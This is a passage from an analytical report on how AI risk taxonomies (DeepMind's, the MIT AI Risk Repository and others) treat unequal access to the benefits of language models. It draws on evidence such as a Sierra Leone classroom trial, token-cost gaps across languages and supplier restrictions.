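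The result supports part of the argument behind the access entry. Equal access widened the gap between strong and weak pupils in the same classroom. But pupils in Sierra Leone, a poor country, learned more because they were given devices and a model, which suggests that wider access could narrow the gap with richer places. How much it would narrow depends on what pupils elsewhere gain from the same tool, which the trial did not measure.

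It is also weaker evidence about skill in using a model than it may seem. The researchers measured skill in mathematics, and they only suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers could not match conversations to individual test results. Some evidence suggests that pupils can learn the skill by using the model. Ghahramani reports that the share of questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, although this relies on another Gemini model to classify the questions.

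The result might have been quite different without the devices, the training and a monitor in every school. A school given only free accounts would have had none of these.

### Limits set by suppliers

Someone who has a phone, an internet connection and plenty of skill, and who speaks a language that models handle well, still needs a company to let her use its model. Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss this in the access entry, although a company's refusal can exclude people as completely as the lack of an internet connection.

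Price is the most common limit. A subscription of $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is half a percent of an income of $48,000 and almost a quarter of an income of $1,000. Where the local currency is falling, a price set in dollars keeps rising for local customers. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian firm with an unchanged dollar bill paid 51% more in naira. A supplier may also exclude a whole country because of sanctions, local law or its own policy, or reserve its strongest model for organisations it has vetted.

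Some of these limits exist for good reasons. Weidinger and colleagues recommended in 2021 that developers obstruct access for people who would use a model to do harm. This conflicts with wide access because companies usually cannot recognise such people when they sign up, and have to rely on signs such as a person's country, employer, bank card or identity papers. People without a bank card or the right papers are often poor, and many of them are the people the access entry is about.

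Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 applicants intend fraud, and that a company accepts only registered businesses. The rule might keep out 9 of the 10, along with 40,000 honest people who trade without registration, or about 4,400 honest people for each fraudster. That is far too many to exclude to prevent ordinary scams, but it may be justified if the 9 could have used the model to make a pathogen. So the case for restriction depends mostly on how much damage the model makes possible, and it is strongest for a few dangerous abilities. Blocking those abilities for everyone, while leaving the rest of the model open, reduces access much less than blocking people does. The loss is also smaller if the public can use another model that is nearly as good.

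In the Sierra Leone trial, Google restricted Gemini to pupils aged 13 or over, presumably to protect younger children. The plan was to move younger pupils to another mathematics class during the Gemini lessons. Where a school had no room to do so, the researchers left classes with many younger pupils out of the trial, which excluded some older pupils too.

### Use by country and signs of narrowing

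Anthropic's Economic Index and Microsoft's AI diffusion reports compare AI use between countries, and the 2025 editions of both found that people in richer countries used AI more. Anthropic counts only use of its own model, Claude, so it misses people who use only other models and has little data on countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Microsoft starts from data on devices that run its software and adjusts for those that don't, so its estimates are weakest for countries where most people go online by phone, which are often poorer. Neither method shows whether people who don't use AI are unable to or uninterested, and the access entry covers only those who would like to use it.

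Falling prices are the best evidence that gaps may narrow. By Somide's figures, the Amharic service would cost $1.35 million a year on GPT-5 but $49,500 on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, because Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens for Amharic and each token costs about a ninth as much. That is less than the English service would cost on GPT-5, so the choice of model can affect a business's costs more than the language does. Somide suggests that developers can switch without losing quality, but the accuracy scores behind this are all for GPT-4o and do not measure how well Gemma 4 answers in Amharic.

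Roy and colleagues are less hopeful about open-weight models. Bengali needs about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, against 1.56 times on GPT-4o, so a school that avoids fees by running either model on its own computers will find it slower and need more memory for Bengali. But both models are old. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models split text in the same way as GPT-5, and Somide found that Gemma 4 had the lowest average multiple for African languages of the 11 tokenizers in the main comparison.

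Open weights also let outsiders repair a model. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens to a trained model so that characters that had each taken several tokens took only one. They tested this on a small Llama model in 12 languages. The model's internal state after reading text encoded with the added tokens was often similar to its state after reading the same text encoded with the original ones. This is promising, but similar internal states do not guarantee equally good answers.

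Running a model at home or in a school requires a computer with enough memory, which AI data centres have made scarce. IDC expects computer prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, according to Gangwar. People can use a free online version without such a computer or a subscription, but they still need a phone and a data plan.

None of these studies traces every step of either proposed feedback loop. Google tested pupils at the start and end of one term, but did not check whether those who gained most later got better devices or used more AI. The token studies show that developers serve some languages badly, but not that high costs lead to fewer applications, or that fewer applications leave the next model with less text to learn from. Hindi's large improvement shows that a language can escape such a loop, if one exists, but Amharic and Yoruba have remained far behind.

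The memory shortage comes closest to a complete chain of cause and effect. Demand for AI raises the price of memory, cheap phones disappear from the market, and some people who would have used one to go online stay offline. The last step is unmeasured, because IDC forecasts phone shipments, not how many people will go without a phone.

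## How later risk taxonomies kept, merged or dropped the risk

### DeepMind's revision of 2023

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind revised the access entry again when they extended the taxonomy to systems that produce images, sound and video as well as text. They renamed the risk "Unfair distribution of benefits from model access" and moved it from last to first place in its area. They define it as "unfairly allocating or withholding benefits from certain groups" because of limits on hardware, software or skills, or because of the setting in which people use a system, such as their geographic region, internet speed or devices.

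Unlike the old heading, the new one describes the gap as unfair. Anyone who applies the new definition has to decide which gaps are unfair, and the taxonomy offers no standard for that. The word "withholding" also suggests that somebody is holding the benefit back. It fits a company that refuses to serve a country better than it fits a valley that has no internet cable because nobody thought it worthwhile to lay one.

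The 2023 definition no longer mentions language. Weidinger and colleagues put language under a separate risk, "Unfair capability distribution", with the example of a model that gives worse output for prompts in languages other than English. This removes most of the overlap between access and performance, but someone who speaks only a language the model cannot handle now counts as experiencing poor performance rather than exclusion.

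Their example of unfair access is that people with generative AI may get better chances of being hired and promoted. They mark it as hypothetical, so the risk is still a forecast, as it was in 2022. This example is better than the earlier one about broadband and virtual assistants because people compete for jobs, so those without access can lose out to those who have it, as well as missing the benefit themselves. If a clerk gets a promotion because a model helps her write better reports, a colleague without a model loses that promotion.

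### The MIT repository's merged category

A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology holds 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, explain how they sorted them. They started from the six areas of the 2022 DeepMind paper, because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review and had been updated over several publications. They then tried to fit a batch of risks into its categories, changed the categories where the fit was poor, and repeated the process until every relevant risk had a place. The access entry changed along the way:

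| Stage | Heading |
|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2021 and 2022 | Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints |
| DeepMind, 2023 | Unfair distribution of benefits from model access |
| MIT, after the first 100 risks | Unfair distribution of benefits |
| MIT, after the next 100 risks | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |

The shorter name probably comes from DeepMind's 2023 version, since Slattery and colleagues added descriptions from that paper to their coding rules at the same stage. The heading first lost its mention of constraints, then its mention of access, and finally gained a different subject.

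The finished category, number 6.1, covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, "especially those with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", which leads to an unequal distribution of benefits and a more unequal society. Under this definition, people with access gain power, so someone with a chatbot on her phone belongs to the same group as the owner of a data centre. People who have neither are included only by implication.

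PromptRiskDB, a website about threats to AI systems, reproduces the database's record for the access entry on its page *Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints*. The record places the entry in category 6.1 and classifies the risk as an unintended result of human decisions that arises after a model's release. The website derives its suggested defences from the attack methods connected with each risk. Unequal access can arise without an attack, for example where a village has no broadband, so the page lists no attack methods and therefore no defences, although cheaper data plans would be an obvious remedy.

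The same category contains a risk with a very similar name, *Unequal distribution of harms and benefits*. PromptRiskDB's entry for it quotes a warning that AI industries tend towards monopoly. Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and can then acquire still more of all three. This is also a feedback loop, but it operates between producers and doesn't depend on unequal access to their products.

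Exclusion and concentration can move in opposite directions. If one company gave everyone a free model, a phone and a connection, nobody would be excluded, but the company would become extremely powerful. If a hundred small companies competed and each charged $20 a month, none would have much power, but many people in poor countries could not afford any of them. A government that learned only that risk 6.1 had increased would not know whether to break up a company or subsidise data plans.

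There is still a case for the merger. In their longer description of the category, Slattery and colleagues point out that advanced AI takes so much computing power, expertise and money that a few companies or governments may come to control it. Those few may then build systems that reflect their own narrow perspectives and serve other people badly. A monopolist can also charge higher prices, which excludes more users. The description also mentions barriers to access, including language, paywalls, hardware and internet access. Readers can recover further detail because the database links each risk to quotations and page numbers from its source, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

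However, the description also covers access to critical resources, which people may be denied when AI becomes part of services such as welfare, insurance and hospitals. A subscription to an AI system would not help a man whose welfare claim the system wrongly rejected. Appealing to a human official may help him, but it would not help a villager without broadband.

The merger also makes the repository's statistics hard to interpret. Slattery and colleagues found risks of type 6.1 in 41% of the documents, compared with 16% for unequal performance across groups. The share that discusses people who cannot use AI could be smaller than 41%. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, for example, is included in that figure, but the code alone does not show whether the report discusses excluded users, dominant companies or both.

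The documents present 35% of the risks in the category as intentional and 33% as unintentional, and leave the rest unclear. One would expect an even split if the category mixed companies that seek dominance with users who are left out as a side effect. But the split is weak evidence of such a mixture, because Slattery and colleagues attribute it to vague descriptions, and risks from competition between developers, a more uniform category, are split almost as evenly.

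The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, already includes automatic classifications of its incidents into the MIT categories. The database records events rather than lasting conditions, such as a village never having had an internet connection, so readers will probably learn little about excluded users from the number of incidents under 6.1.

### Another way to divide the harms

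Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, into five types. Their taxonomy has no single category for unequal access. "Opportunity loss" occurs when an algorithm keeps people from things like housing, work or social services. "Service or benefit loss" affects people who use a system that works badly for their group. The paper briefly mentions digital divides under "macro socio-economic harms", which are harms to society at large.

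In this scheme, a job applicant whom a screening program unfairly rejects suffers opportunity loss, and a speaker whom a voice assistant misunderstands suffers benefit loss. Someone with no device falls under digital divides. The scheme separates people by their contact with the system, which makes it more useful than the MIT category for deciding what to do. A developer can correct the screening program or the voice assistant, but may be unable to do much about the missing device. The scheme still puts digital divides in the same category as power imbalances, exploited workers and sudden crashes in financial markets.

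Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. This definition fits the applicant and the speaker well, but much less so a person who has never heard of language models, since she may miss a benefit without experiencing anything. They acknowledge that their focus on academic literature left out much work by community advocates. People without devices or internet connections are unlikely to write computing papers, so a review of this kind has the same weakness as DeepMind's original method.

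They also criticise taxonomies organised around one kind of model, and cite the 2022 DeepMind paper as an example. They argue that such taxonomies are useful to people who work on a single model, but less so to people who build products that combine several models, where the harms depend heavily on context. Here they explicitly criticise the taxonomy's design, but not its access entry.

The later taxonomies that changed the entry did not argue that the earlier version was wrong. DeepMind's 2023 paper presents its taxonomy as a synthesis of earlier work and gives no reason for the new heading. Slattery and colleagues observe that few taxonomies describe how they are revised, and they published a detailed record of their own revisions. In it they explain that they broadened several labels to cover more than language models and added a category for the welfare of AI systems, but they do not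 say why they combined power with the distribution of benefits.

### Why tests leave the risk out

Tests of language models tend to omit unequal access. Among the documents in the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues found no risk of type 6.1 in SafetyBench (2023), in a safety assessment of Chinese language models (2023) or in two versions of a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (2024 and 2025). They found no socioeconomic or environmental risks of any kind in a 2023 catalogue of language model evaluations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

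The reason lies in how such tests work. A tester gives the model a fixed set of prompts and scores its answers. If the prompts are x1 to xn, f(x) is the model's answer to a prompt and s is the score for that answer, the result is

S = [s(x1, f(x1)) + … + s(xn, f(xn))] ÷ n.

This formula does not depend on who can use the model. S is the same whether everyone has a phone or only one person in ten does, so no choice of prompts can make it measure access. If the test counts only harmful answers, a model that nobody can use may get a perfect score. This is why DeepMind could illustrate most of the risks in its 2021 taxonomy with a question and an answer, but not those in the sixth area.

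Testers can still use prompts to measure one part of the problem. Suppose 60% of a country's people have a device and a connection, and the model works in the languages of half of those people. Then at most 30% of the population can benefit. Testers can translate the prompts to find out which languages the model handles, but they need a survey to find out how many people are connected. They also need to know which languages the connected people speak, because these may differ from the languages of the population as a whole.

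Using one model to test another does not solve this. Weidinger and colleagues see some promise in having language models write test prompts and judge the answers, since this is faster than building a test by hand. But they point out that the method mainly suits risks from unsafe output and is less useful for finding what a system omits or cannot do. For example, generating test questions in Yoruba would not show whether Yoruba speakers can afford to use the system.

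Studies of people using a model come closer to measuring exclusion, but they can't show the effect of lacking a device, because researchers either recruit people who already have one or supply one, as Google did in its Sierra Leone trial. To measure exclusion fully, researchers have to start from a whole population, including people who never appear in a company's records.

The difficulty of testing does not explain every omission. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a profile of generative AI risks as part of its guidance on risk management. Slattery and colleagues matched the profile to ten of their 24 categories, including environmental harm, but not to category 6.1 or the neighbouring category on inequality and jobs. An organisation can manage a risk it cannot test with prompts, for instance by asking before a launch which customers will be unable to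 use the new service.

### The shortage of evaluations

DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy was meant to show which risks researchers had evaluated and which they had neglected. Weidinger and colleagues gathered every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They sorted each evaluation by type of output, by risk area and by whether it examined the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, or its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

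Three quarters of the evaluations tested text. There were 83 for representation harms such as stereotyping, but few for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Most tested capabilities, and few examined how people interact with a system or its wider effects. Both gaps affect unequal access, because it is a socioeconomic harm and because Weidinger and colleagues assign the fair distribution of benefits to the study of wider effects. For example, they suggest comparing the take-up of AI tools across countries.

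The survey's rules caused part of the shortage. The survey counted an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system. This excluded national statistics on phones and internet connections, which directly measure two of the constraints. Where no evaluation exists, Weidinger and colleagues conclude that a risk "cannot currently be evaluated" in generative AI. This is too pessimistic for unequal access, because researchers can combine existing statistics with tests of a model's languages and prices.

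The survey is also three years old. The Sierra Leone trial and the studies of token costs would probably qualify today, since both report results for particular generative AI systems. They fill part of the gap, but a study that compared the incomes of people with and without access over several years would fill much more of it.

### Access as a property of the system

The MIT category leaves out the question of what a person needs in order to use a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put that question at the centre. They distinguish a model's release, which makes it available, from access to it, which depends on whether people can actually use it. They divide access into three parts:

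- Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run or use a system.
- Technical usability concerns software features, such as an interface that people can operate without programming.
- Utility concerns qualities such as the languages a system handles and whether it works with text, images or sound.

Most of the constraints in DeepMind's entry have a place here. Hardware falls under resourcing, and language under utility. "Software", which DeepMind did not explain, has a clear meaning under technical usability. The treatment of skill changes more. DeepMind treated skill as something a user may lack, but how much a person needs also depends on the product, and a good interface can reduce it. This shifts some responsibility from the user, who would otherwise need training, to the developer.

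Prices from early 2025 show how much release and access can differ. Anyone could download DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, but Solaiman and colleagues put the recommended hardware at eight specialised processors costing about $32,000 each. The total was about $256,000 before servers and maintenance. Using the model through an online service cost $1.10 per million tokens of output. At that price, a school generating a million tokens a day would take about 640 years to spend $256,000 on output. The online service gives such a school far more access than the right to download the model, as long as the school has a connection and the company keeps offering the service.

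The hardware requirement can be reduced, however. Running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took at least 11 processors with each parameter stored in 16 bits, but only eight with each stored in 8 bits. A much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. Both methods can reduce the quality of the answers, so people with little money may have access to a weaker model than richer people use.

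Solaiman and colleagues also list the risks of easier access alongside its benefits, whereas DeepMind placed unequal access and malicious use in separate areas. A simple interface helps people who cannot program, whether they are nurses or criminals. High prices may deter someone who wants to produce harmful material in bulk.

The framework describes how accessible a system is, not who remains excluded or whether inequality grows as a result. It therefore works well in place of the access entry's list of constraints, but it can't replace the rest of the argument. It also focuses closely on people who want to host, study or adapt a model. For models that only their developers run, its comparison lists the hosting cost as "deployer supplied". Ordinary users of those models are more likely to have trouble with the price, the connection or the device.

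### Access to AI assistants and the sharing of benefits

DeepMind researchers returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), whose first author, Gabriel, also co-wrote the original taxonomy. According to a passage quoted in PromptRiskDB's *Current access risks*, many communities cannot easily use AI because companies deliberately do not release systems, charge too much for them, or build systems that need more hardware, computing power or bandwidth than people have. The first two reasons are decisions by suppliers, which the 2021 and 2022 entries did not mention. Including them makes it easier to identify who could remove the barrier.

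In the same work's passage on PromptRiskDB's *Entrenchment and exacerbation of existing inequalities*, the authors also expect AI assistants to reproduce the inequities of present AI systems unless developers design against them, and they warn of "novel, previously unknown, inequities". This goes beyond the original argument, in which people who were already better off gain most. An assistant that negotiates prices or finds job vacancies could create a gap between two people with the same income if only one of them has it. The authors reason by analogy with earlier systems, so their expectation is better supported for familiar barriers such as price than for inequities that nobody has yet seen.

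In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) treat exclusion as a problem for international policy. They argue that AI development on its current course may shut billions of people out of the benefits of AI, and that existing institutions have no systematic way to spread AI fairly around the world while managing its risks. They propose a framework for sharing the benefits, including access to AI itself. An agreement of this kind could give a villager a claim against a developer in another country, which Rawls's principles do not clearly provide.
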